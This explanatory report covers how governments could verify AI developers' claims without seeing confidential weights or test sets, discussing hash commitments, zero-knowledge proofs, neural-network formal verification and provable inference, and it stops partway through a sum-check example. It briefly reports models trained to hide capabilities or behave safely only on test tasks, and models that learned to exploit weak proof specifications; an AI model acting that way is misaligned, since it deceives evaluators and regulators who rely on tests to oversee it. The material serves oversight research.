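# Verifying Claims About AI Systems for Governments Without Exposing Confidential Details

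## What has to be checked and what has to stay secret

In AI governance, verification means checking what a developer says about an AI system against evidence that an outsider can test. Governments have begun to write rules for systems whose inner workings they never see, so they rely heavily on statements that only the developer can confirm. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers, lists the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests and the use of a system after release among the things worth checking. It adds that the check must not compromise the system's security or expose proprietary information. This condition turns what would otherwise be a mostly administrative task into one that draws on cryptography, computer security and mathematical logic.

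Suppose a company submits a language model to a government institute for a safety test, and the model passes. Three months later, the company tells a regulator that the model it now serves to the public is the one that passed. The regulator has the test report and an ordinary account on the company's service, but these aren't enough to tell whether the claim is true.

The difficulty is in defining "the same model". A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does, and a company can run quite different weights under one product name. Inference, which means running the finished model on an input to get an output, takes place on the company's machines. A user sends text through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which outside programs query the service, and receives text back.

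Companies have ordinary reasons to change the models they serve. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mention that smaller models and compressed copies cost less to run, and that a provider under heavy load may send requests to whichever variant is available. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that oversight gives companies another reason to swap models, because the version that sells best may differ from the one that does best in an audit.

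A released model can differ from the one that was tested without any deceit. ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes a case that the developer disclosed. The foundation, a nonprofit that runs a reasoning benchmark called ARC-AGI, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024. The preview scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with the limits lifted. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, and OpenAI confirmed that it was a different model, tuned for chat and products. The two tests used different settings, so the drop in scores does not precisely measure the difference between the models. Still, a regulator who had recorded the December score under "o3" would have had an accurate score for a model that was never released to the public.

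Querying the service from outside provides only limited evidence. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its compressed copy, the classifiers performed at about chance level. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that a dishonest provider may substitute another model on only a small share of requests, while honest providers differ in how they serve the same model, so a strict test could wrongly flag them. Stronger evidence has to come from the developer's side of the interface, where the confidential details are.

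### Secrets on both sides

The company could most directly prove its claims by handing over its weights, but companies refuse, mostly for reasons a government would share. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and a leak would permanently give others the benefit of that spending, along with any dangerous abilities the model has. Companies also have reason to hide the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections that use the weights). Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival gains a lot by learning how those improvements work. Training data can contain personal information that privacy law protects. It can also contain copyrighted work, in which case secrecy serves the less respectable purpose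 of making the company harder to sue.

Government evaluators also have secrets to protect, chiefly the test questions. If the questions get into training data, later scores measure memorization. A developer who knows the test can also tune a model for it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes training a model to hide its real capabilities on the test tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software used the steering wheel's position, the speed and the air pressure to infer that a car was undergoing an emissions test, then changed how the engine's controls worked. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is under way and controls the system throughout.

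Some test material is itself sensitive. A set of questions about cyberattacks may contain the knowledge that the evaluator hopes the model lacks. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced agreements with developers that support testing in classified environments, and noted that developers frequently give its evaluators models with weaker safeguards or none. In such a test, both the evaluator's material and the developer's model would do harm if they leaked.

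Ordinary disclosure can't protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions. Giving the evaluator the weights exposes the developer. If the evaluator instead uses the developer's API, as is common, the questions go to the developer's servers, and the evaluator has only a promise that nobody records them. Some developers offer customers "zero data retention", but it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify that the policy is being followed. For this reason, ARC-AGI has a "semi-private" set of questions for commercial models and a fully private set that is held back.

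Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as a situation in which one party requires information that the other wants to hide. When this happens in both directions, they call it a mutual privacy problem. They count assurances as information, which matters because a developer may reasonably want assurance that an evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluation, but this reveals the evaluator's questions to the developer.

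The same structure also appears outside safety testing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) is about a public agency that scores grant applications with a supplier's model. The supplier keeps its weights secret, the agency may want to hide its scoring rubric even from the supplier's machines, and applicants must not be able to work out the scoring logic. Auditors still have to confirm that the agency used the configuration it declared.

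There are two objections to letting evaluators keep their methods secret. Outsiders can judge an evaluation better if they can see it, and developers can help more if they know what the evaluator is attempting. Anthropic made the second point after an early audit by the group now called METR, saying it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, and that deeper access to the model would bring most of the benefits of collaboration. They concede that evaluators would then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. That seems worth accepting for tests that touch on national security, but the case for openness is much stronger for a test of, say, accuracy in arithmetic.

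A government could also rely on human auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors deep access to confidential material, as in financial audit. It argues that publication alone cannot justify trust in AI companies, because the relevant details are often legitimately secret. Human audit will probably remain important however cryptography develops, but it has two weaknesses that matter in the opening case. An accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, and everyone has to trust the auditor. Auditors can also be denied access for reasons unrelated to secrecy about the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a report from unnamed sources that the White House had asked both firms to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed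 them.

### Four types of claim

A claim is a statement by a developer that is precise enough to be true or false. Cryptographers call the party that produces the evidence the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. The prover is usually the developer, and the verifier is a government body or an auditor acting for it. Developers make four types of claims, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to verify: which model is running, how it scored on tests, how they trained it and how it will behave.

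To establish which model is running, the verifier has to connect a known file to a computation, both of which exist in the present. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives the example of a bank that must show an auditor that its credit scores come from the model the regulator approved, although the model is proprietary and the bank trained it on sensitive data. The auditor needs to know only that the model is the approved one, and does not need to see its details. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a technique for matching a model across training, testing and deployment is one to four years from being feasible, and calls the technology very close to production-ready.

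To check a claim about a score, the verifier needs to know that the test ran on the model in question, which settings and questions were used, and who marked the answers. Changing the settings alone raised the o3 preview's score from 76% to 88%. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) defines such a claim formally. A generator turns random strings into test inputs, a yes-or-no rule marks each of the model's outputs, and the score is the expected share of inputs on which the rule gives a yes. Estimating that share to within a margin *g* takes on the order of 1/*g*² marked answers, so a margin of one percentage point requires about ten thousand, each of which may need a human judge. Under the proposed protocols, the model's owner does most of this work and the auditor checks a much smaller number of answers.

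Claims about training are hard to check afterwards because the finished weights contain no readable record of the training data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) distinguishes assessment, which finds out what data a developer used, from verification, which confirms or refutes a claim that a given model was trained on a given dataset. Inspecting the dataset is not enough to verify the claim, because the developer may have trained on a different one. Denials are even harder to verify, because a developer who says a certain book played no part in training has to account for everything that did.

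Claims about a model's behaviour cover inputs that nobody has tried, and a model that has answered ten thousand questions correctly may still fail disastrously on the next. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that even developers find many properties of their own advanced models hard to verify, because current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not reliable enough. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that capabilities and safety are also difficult to derive from facts about training. The usual substitute is to run a test, but this only supports a claim about the model's score, and regulators care mostly about its future behaviour.

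Claims about a system's identity are usually easier to check than claims about its behaviour, but there are exceptions. Researchers have used formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, to check the behaviour of small neural networks that steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Identity is hard to establish when the product is a changing set of several models with input and output filters.

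### Fixing a model without showing it

The basic tool for checking claims about identity is the hash function, which takes a file of any length and returns a short string (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). The string identifies the file, because the same file always gives the same string and changing a single weight gives a completely different one.

A plain hash leaks information in one way, by letting anyone who can guess the file confirm the guess. If the company had secretly built its product on a model that everyone can download, a competitor could hash each downloadable candidate and look for a match. Guessing is impractical for weights that a company trained in secret, but easy for something short, such as a test score. Mixing in a random value before hashing prevents this and turns the hash into a commitment. In the opening case, this would work as follows.

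1. On the day of the test the company takes its weights *w*, picks a long random number *r* and keeps both secret.
2. It computes *c* = H(*r*, *w*), the hash of the random number followed by the weights, and publishes *c*.
3. The institute confirms that the model under test is the one behind *c*, and writes *c* into its report.
4. Three months later the company "opens" the commitment to an inspector by showing *r* and the weights it now uses. The inspector computes the hash again. If the company has changed any weight since the test, the result no longer matches *c*.

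*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) names the two properties that make this work. The commitment is hiding, meaning nobody learns anything about the weights from *c*. It is also binding, meaning the company cannot produce a different file that matches *c*. Binding depends on how hard it is to find two files with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than 256-bit strings, but a brute-force search for one would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far beyond any computer.

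A commitment alone has several limits. Step 4 shows the weights to an inspector, which the company wanted to avoid. The commitment *c* also doesn't establish which file the servers load when a member of the public asks a question. It covers only what was hashed, so the company could keep the same weights and remove a safety filter without breaking the match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes hashing the code that runs the model as well. Any change to what was hashed breaks the match, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the company fixed a harmless bug or removed the model's caution about explosives.

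### What a proof has to achieve

Zero-knowledge proofs address the first two of these gaps. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement might be that an answer came from the weights behind *c*. According to Balan and colleagues, a user with only API access could then check that a provider is serving the model it committed to.

A zero-knowledge proof must have three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince an honest verifier of a true statement, so a company that kept its word passes. Soundness means that a prover has only a negligible chance of convincing an honest verifier of a false statement, so a company that swapped the weights almost certainly fails. If one random challenge catches a cheating company half the time, the company has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of passing a hundred independent challenges. Zero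 knowledge means that the regulator learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement, even if it records the entire exchange.

Tests on outputs cannot match this. *API-TAIL* requires a false-alarm rate of at most 0.10 for every honest provider it evaluates. That is a demanding standard for a statistical audit, but it still allows an honest company to fail one audit in ten, so completeness is only approximate. A regulator could reasonably open an inquiry after a failed audit but would be unwise to impose a fine on that basis.

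Many practical proof systems are "arguments", which are sound only against a prover with limited computing power. Some need a trusted party to generate public starting data without bias, so anyone relying on the proof also relies on that party. A non-interactive proof needs no input from the verifier, so a developer can produce it once and several governments can each check it without trusting the others' inspectors.

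### Where the agenda came from

The idea of verifying developers' statements took shape in a report that grew out of an April 2019 workshop. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) observed that companies had adopted ethical principles that outsiders could not hold them to. It defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments, and it criticized most claims about AI development as too vague to assess. Its examples of what developers typically promise include not creating or selling systems that are intended to cause harm. Cryptography cannot help verify that promise until someone specifies what would count as breaking it.

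They sorted the remedies into institutions, software and hardware. Under software they concentrated on audit trails (tamper-resistant logs of how people built and ran a system), interpretability (the study of why a model produces its outputs), and machine learning that protects the privacy of data and models. They considered formal verification of machine-learning models to be at an early stage. They also borrowed from safety engineering the practice of separating a claim from the evidence and from the argument that links the two. In the opening case, the matching commitment is evidence, and it takes a long argument to get from there to the claim that the public is safe.

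A 2024 survey by Reuel and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* the next year, turned this programme into a list of open technical problems. Their chapter on verification covers data, computing power, models and deployment. They ask, as a regulator would, how anyone can verify that the deployed version of a model is the one that was audited. In the solution they sketch, secure hardware issues a certificate for the system that the auditor examined, a public registry stores it, and users receive a matching certificate with each output. They warn, however, that the computing overhead would confine the scheme to a few critical systems, and that developers may change their models more often than auditors can examine them.

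*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, describes four levels of assurance. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

### Five questions for any method

How much a government can conclude from a given method depends on the answers to five questions.

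1. What exactly does it establish? The auditor in the banking example ends up with a proof that a certain network computed certain scores. Before issuing a certificate, the auditor in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* must still confirm where the approved inputs came from, that the proved statement matches the property the regulator requires, and that the bank has deployed the system intact.
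2. What does it leak? An early demonstration of private evaluation, which Bucknall and colleagues discuss, hid the weights from the evaluator but revealed the architecture. Between rival states, the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns, even the location or capacity of a data centre can give away something of strategic value.
3. What must the verifier take on trust? The answer may be a mathematical assumption, a chip maker or the party that set up a proof system. The same brief considers the confidential-computing features of recent chips usable for some checks already, yet unlikely to withstand every state-level attacker.
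4. What does it cost at the size of current models? A method that works on a small network may be out of reach for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, and Reuel and colleagues name computational overhead as the main obstacle to zero-knowledge proofs about larger models.
5. Can a government run the check itself? Brundage and colleagues urged readers in 2020 to ask who is in a position to scrutinise a mechanism in practice, as well as what it can substantiate in theory. A ministry that has to hire the developer's own engineers to interpret a proof is back to taking the developer's word.

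## Mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour

Formal verification can settle some claims about a model's behaviour that tests can't. For small networks, a computer can sometimes prove a claim about infinitely many inputs in a few seconds. Nobody has done this for a whole large language model. One obstacle is size, and the other is that the claims regulators care about most are hard to state in a provable form.

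A specification is the exact statement to prove. For a neural network *f*, it usually has the form "for every input *x* in a set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) lies in a set *Y*". If the network classifies road signs, *X* might contain every picture that differs only slightly, in each pixel, from one photograph of a stop sign, and *Y* might contain every output that ranks "stop sign" first. A proof would then rule out any misreading caused by such small changes, including changes chosen by an attacker, but it would not cover a different photograph.

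### Bounds and cases

Many of the networks in this field consist of weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The basic proof technique, bound propagation, starts from the range of each input and calculates a range for every later quantity in the network. For example, to find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the top of the range for inputs with positive weights and the bottom for inputs with negative weights. These ranges can be wider than necessary, but they always include every possible value, so if the final range lies inside *Y*, the claim is true.

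Ranges that are too wide can leave a true claim unproved. Take a tiny network that computes the distance between two numbers:

|x₁ − x₂| = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies in [0, 1].
2. By the same reasoning, ReLU(x₂ − x₁) lies in [0, 1].
3. Adding the two ranges gives [0, 2], which doesn't rule out an output of 1.6.

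The calculation lets both terms equal 1 at once, which could only happen if each input were larger than the other. Splitting the proof into two cases rules this out. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1, which proves the claim.

A network with *n* ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so practical tools split as little as possible. They carry linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. If z = x₁ − x₂, the two terms in the example are at most (z + 1)/2 and (1 − z)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the claim follows without splitting. If the formulas are too loose to prove the claim, the tool splits on one ReLU and tries again in each half, a procedure called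 branch and bound. It ends with a proof, a counterexample (an actual input that breaks the claim), or a timeout that leaves the question open.

### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

The field's standard example comes from aviation. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an algorithm that extends a classic method for solving systems of linear inequalities to handle ReLUs. They applied it to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the two aircraft's situation, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One specification requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and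 a few never finished. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means in practice that nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

By 2026 the same checks were routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, in which the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Three tools settled all 186 of the aircraft questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. The claim was true in 139 cases and false in 47.

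The contest has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 16 benchmarks in the main track, and a year later there were 24, with 3,373 questions between them. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the questions, or 94%. Its results on six of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

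| Benchmark | Weights in the network | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

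Most of the image questions resemble the stop-sign example. For VGGNet-16, they range from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 input values. The sentence benchmark is closer to what a regulator might ask. It uses questions such as whether the user is talking to a machine, represents each question and its paraphrases as points in a 30-dimensional space, and draws a box around them. The specification requires a small classifier to classify every point in the box the same way. The classifier failed for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, so verification at this size often disproves a desirable claim.

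A government that relies on such a result also relies on the tool's code. The organisers recorded at least one incorrect answer, or a missing counterexample, for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. Another tool, ACT, settled all 200 vision-transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN settled 61.5%. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well as ACT. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Many proofs also treat numbers as exact, but chips round them, so a claim proved by a tiny margin can fail when the model runs.

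VGGNet-16 is about the size of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. A model with 500 billion weights would be about 3,600 times larger than VGGNet-16. Size alone understates the difference, because VGGNet-16 has no attention, the operation language models use to relate the parts of a text to one another. The vision transformers in the contest have attention, but they are about seven million times smaller than a 500-billion-weight model.

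### Language models, one piece at a time

Language poses a further problem because text has no obvious equivalent of a slightly changed pixel. *X* could be every text up to a certain length, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and a checker that can only query the model may have to try them all. A feasible proof needs an input set with more structure, such as every text that matches a certain pattern.

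Researchers have meanwhile verified parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on how attention behaves in the first two layers of GPT-2, taking about one second per sample for the first layer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines single layers of models with up to about two billion weights, focusing on the simplified stand-ins that researchers train to imitate a layer. The parts of a stand-in carry readable labels such as "pathogen". An auditor might use these labels to decide whether a request is dangerous, so it matters whether the stand-in still matches the real layer after someone rewords the request.

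In GPT-2, the mismatch grew so large in the later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the labels mean much. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut the proven limit on the mismatch by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably survived rewording. Much of this seems to be due to GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym. Better proof tools wouldn't help in those cases, because the claim that the model is robust is false.

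### Proofs built on an explanation

Compact proofs, unlike bound propagation, depend on understanding what a network has learned. That understanding comes from mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering the weights into an algorithm that a person can follow. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as writing a program that takes the weights and an explanation of them, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. A good explanation should allow a high bound from a short calculation.

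Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 tiny transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They had trained each model, with roughly 8,000 weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 17 million possible inputs, and testing all of them took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per model and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%.

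The researchers then examined how the models worked and found that a model attends exponentially more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. They used this to show that if such a model answers correctly on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it also answers correctly on the larger set of sequences built from them. A proof along these lines guaranteed 95.3% accuracy on average with about 34 million operations, a reduction of more than a millionfold. Proofs that relied more heavily on the explanation needed about two million operations, but the best of them guaranteed only 70% accuracy.

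The guarantee drops because no explanation accounts for every weight exactly. Small errors remain, and a proof must allow for the worst way they could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not accumulate in practice. If so, the problem will get worse in models with many layers.

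Later work has made some progress on the method but little on the size of the networks it can handle. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that combine reorderings of five objects. Using their explanation of how these networks work, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, three times faster than by trying every input. Explanations from two earlier papers on the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee, so the method can also identify explanations that only sound convincing.

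Someone still had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to derive them automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features across many layers. On a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the method gave meaningful limits within single layers, but the errors over the whole model were too large to guarantee anything. Even if those errors shrank, a regulator could get a guaranteed score only for tasks with an exact rule for scoring every answer, such as picking the largest number, and not for tasks like giving safe medical advice.

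### Proving the software around the model

Many of the promises that a government wants to check concern ordinary software, such as the code that decides who may read the weights or the code that keeps the logs. Specifications for this software are much easier to write. For example, one might require that no account outside a certain list ever gets permission to open the evaluator's questions, or that the service never sends an answer before it has recorded the request. The proof doesn't involve the weights, so the size of the model makes no difference.

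Engineers have done this for demanding programs such as seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language (Yao, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*). The closest precedent for access rules is Cedar, a language in which Amazon's cloud division and other companies write rules about who may do what. Amazon verified Cedar with a specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and tests the working program against that specification (Tan, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*). Those tests matter because a proof about the specification applies to the program only as far as the two agree. Engineers can apply the same techniques to cryptographic protocols.

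Verified software could replace some of the promises evaluators now rely on. A proof that the request-handling code never stores a question would be better evidence than a policy of "zero data retention", provided the evaluator could also confirm that the servers run that code.

Until recently, the labour involved limited such proofs to a few critical programs. According to Tan, each line of code usually needs three to ten lines of proof, and large projects often took experts years. AI is quickly removing this obstacle. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf models written specifications and asked for code with a machine-checked proof. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (an extension of the Rust programming language) and 82% in Dafny, a language in which automatic solvers handle the routine steps. By May 2026, GPT-5.4 had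 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks from this benchmark in Yao's tests, with up to 50 model calls per task and a tool for searching Lean's library. The 423 tasks are a subset, so the two Lean figures aren't strictly comparable, but that can't explain so large an improvement, and stronger models have come out since.

For Dafny, the most recent figure, from Tan, is much lower at 31.1%, but it comes from open-source models trained specially for the purpose and tested on a harder, filtered set of tasks. Before the filtering, training had raised the success rate from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the models were exploiting weak specifications, which they could satisfy without solving the intended problem. Once tasks with such specifications were removed, training raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

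Proofs of larger systems remain difficult. Tan reports weak preliminary results on tasks from a full cryptography library that the messaging service Signal uses. But writing proofs for modest pieces of access and logging code no longer seems to take most of the effort. A government would do better to have its few experts read specifications, since an AI system that can prove almost any true statement will also prove that code meets a specification that requires too little.

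### The argument over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system's effects on the world are acceptable. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out this programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing can't give enough assurance for systems that could cause a catastrophe, because it may miss rare failures. They propose an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or that the chance of a violation stays below a stated limit.

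Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof is about symbols. It cannot show that the world model matches the world, which requires evidence, or that the specification captures what people mean by harm. For example, to prove that an AI system's DNA orders from a laboratory are harmless, someone would need a reliable mathematical account of what each molecule could do inside a human body, and biology has nothing close to that.

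Defenders of the programme accept that nobody can prove a world model correct, but they don't think it has to be exact. It can allow for a wide range of possibilities, as long as the proof covers all of them, though if it allows for too many, almost nothing may pass verification. They also point out that writing the assumptions down lets critics challenge them, whereas the assumptions behind an engineer's judgement usually go unstated. Anyone can recheck a formal proof without trusting the person who produced it. The work need not start again for each system, since the guarantee for one component can serve as an assumption in the proof of the next.

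Chip design offers evidence both for and against the feasibility of proving how a model will behave. Engineers have proved that a circuit for high-precision division is correct, using seven and a half hours of computer time. But they still rely on simulation and random tests for the whole chip, despite decades of work on verification and access to the complete design.

Dickson's objection seems right for claims about harm in the outside world. AI systems that write proofs make the verifier easier to build, but they don't supply the missing knowledge of biology or a definition of harm. The objection is much weaker for claims about access rules and logging, which mostly concern a computer that engineers built to match a written description. Hardware can still fail, and an attacker may get in by a route that the description left out, but security engineers know how to reduce these risks. Governments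 therefore have good reason to ask for proofs about the software around a model now, without waiting for the larger dispute to end.

### Who sees the weights

Proofs about the model itself still raise the problem of secrecy. Bound propagation uses the weights in every calculation, and the program used in a compact proof takes them as input. The regulator therefore needs the weights to run the check itself, and if the developer runs it in private, the regulator has to trust the result the developer reports.

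A zero-knowledge proof could resolve this. It builds on the commitment *c* = H(*r*, *w*), where *w* is the weights and *r* is the secret random number.

1. The developer publishes *c*.
2. The two sides agree on a public program V, which takes weights and an explanation *E* and returns a lower limit on accuracy.
3. The regulator checks the mathematical argument that V never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever weights it receives.
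4. The developer runs V in private. It then gives the regulator a zero-knowledge proof that it knows values *r*, *w* and *E* for which H(*r*, *w*) = *c* and V(*w*, *E*) is at least, say, 0.95.

Compact proofs suit this arrangement well. Gross and colleagues' proofs already consist of a general theorem about the program and a record of running it on particular weights, and the developer needs to hide only the record. Wu and colleagues also require that the limit remain valid even when the explanation is wrong, so the developer could keep its explanation secret as well, and the regulator wouldn't have to trust that explanation. For branch and bound, the developer could leave the search out of the proof and prove only that its final list of cases covers all of *X* and that the bound holds in each.

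The regulator would probably still learn the model's architecture, because V has to fit a particular arrangement of layers. The amount of computation is a larger worry. Proving a computation in zero knowledge takes far more work than performing it, so whether the scheme is practical at all could depend on whether the original computation takes 140 trillion operations or 34 million. Hiding the weights also doesn't make a large model easier to verify, so the scheme can't provide a useful guarantee if none exists when the weights are visible.

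Cryptographers have made more progress in proving the narrower claim that a committed model produced a particular output. *NanoZK* (2026) estimates that checking such a proof for a model with GPT-2's dimensions would take about six minutes, or 30 seconds with twelve processor threads in parallel.

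## Cryptographic proofs that a known model produced a result

*NanoZK* estimated six minutes for a model the size of GPT-2, which looked slow by the end of 2026. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, open-source software that proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. Its test model has 400 billion weights, about 3,000 times as many as GPT-2, and a verifier can check one of its proofs in 17 seconds. Anthropic says in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) that the purpose is to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it.

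In the opening case, the institute would ask for a proof with each test answer. Three months later, the regulator would ask for proofs for some replies from the public service and check them against the same commitment.

### From weights to a short proof

Cryptographers call this kind of proof a zkSNARK, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Succinct" means the proof is small and quick to check compared with the computation it covers. Producing one takes four steps.

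1. The developer converts the weights to whole numbers and publishes a commitment to them. This commitment is more elaborate than a plain hash, because the developer must later prove facts about the weights without opening it.
2. The developer runs the model on a request, sends the reply and keeps what it needs to repeat the computation.
3. Prover software goes through the layers and shows that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights.
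4. The software compresses the result into one file, which the verifier checks against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

The arithmetic in step 3 takes place in a finite field, the set of whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is prime. Results that reach *p* wrap round, like hours on a clock. A common choice of *p* is 2³¹ − 1, about 2.1 billion. Addition and multiplication in a finite field never need rounding, so the prover and verifier always get the same answer. Finite fields also make cheating easy to detect, because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. A verifier who compares them at a random point will almost certainly notice the difference.

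### Why matrix products are cheap to check

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product with only about 3*n*² multiplications. For example, suppose A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], and a prover claims that AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

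1. The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2).
2. It computes Br = (17, 23) and then A(Br) = (63, 143).
3. It multiplies the claimed product by r and gets (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143). The two results match, so it accepts.

If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, the last number would have been 145, and the verifier would have rejected the claim.

The verifier must choose r after the prover has fixed its answer. A prover who knew that r was (1, 2) could change 43 to 45 and 50 to 49 without being caught, because the second row would still give 45 + 98 = 143. When the verifier draws r at random from the whole field, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Practical systems draw r from a larger field to reduce this probability. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to recompute the product.

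### From one product to a whole network

Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to read both matrices, and one of them holds the secret weights. The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised in 1990, removes that need. It replaces each matrix with a formula that reproduces its entries. If the rows and columns are numbered 0 and 1, the formula a(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y gives the entry of A in row x and column y. The formulas for B and the product are b(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y and c(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy. These formulas also accept numbers that match no row or column, and the verifier uses such numbers to test the prover.

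1. The verifier picks a random row and column, say 2 and 3. The claimed product gives c(2, 3) = 100.
2. If the product is right, 100 must equal a(2, 0)·b(0, 3) + a(2, 1)·b(1, 3). The prover sends the polynomial behind this sum, g(k) = a(2, k)·b(k, 3) = 40 + 18k + 2k².
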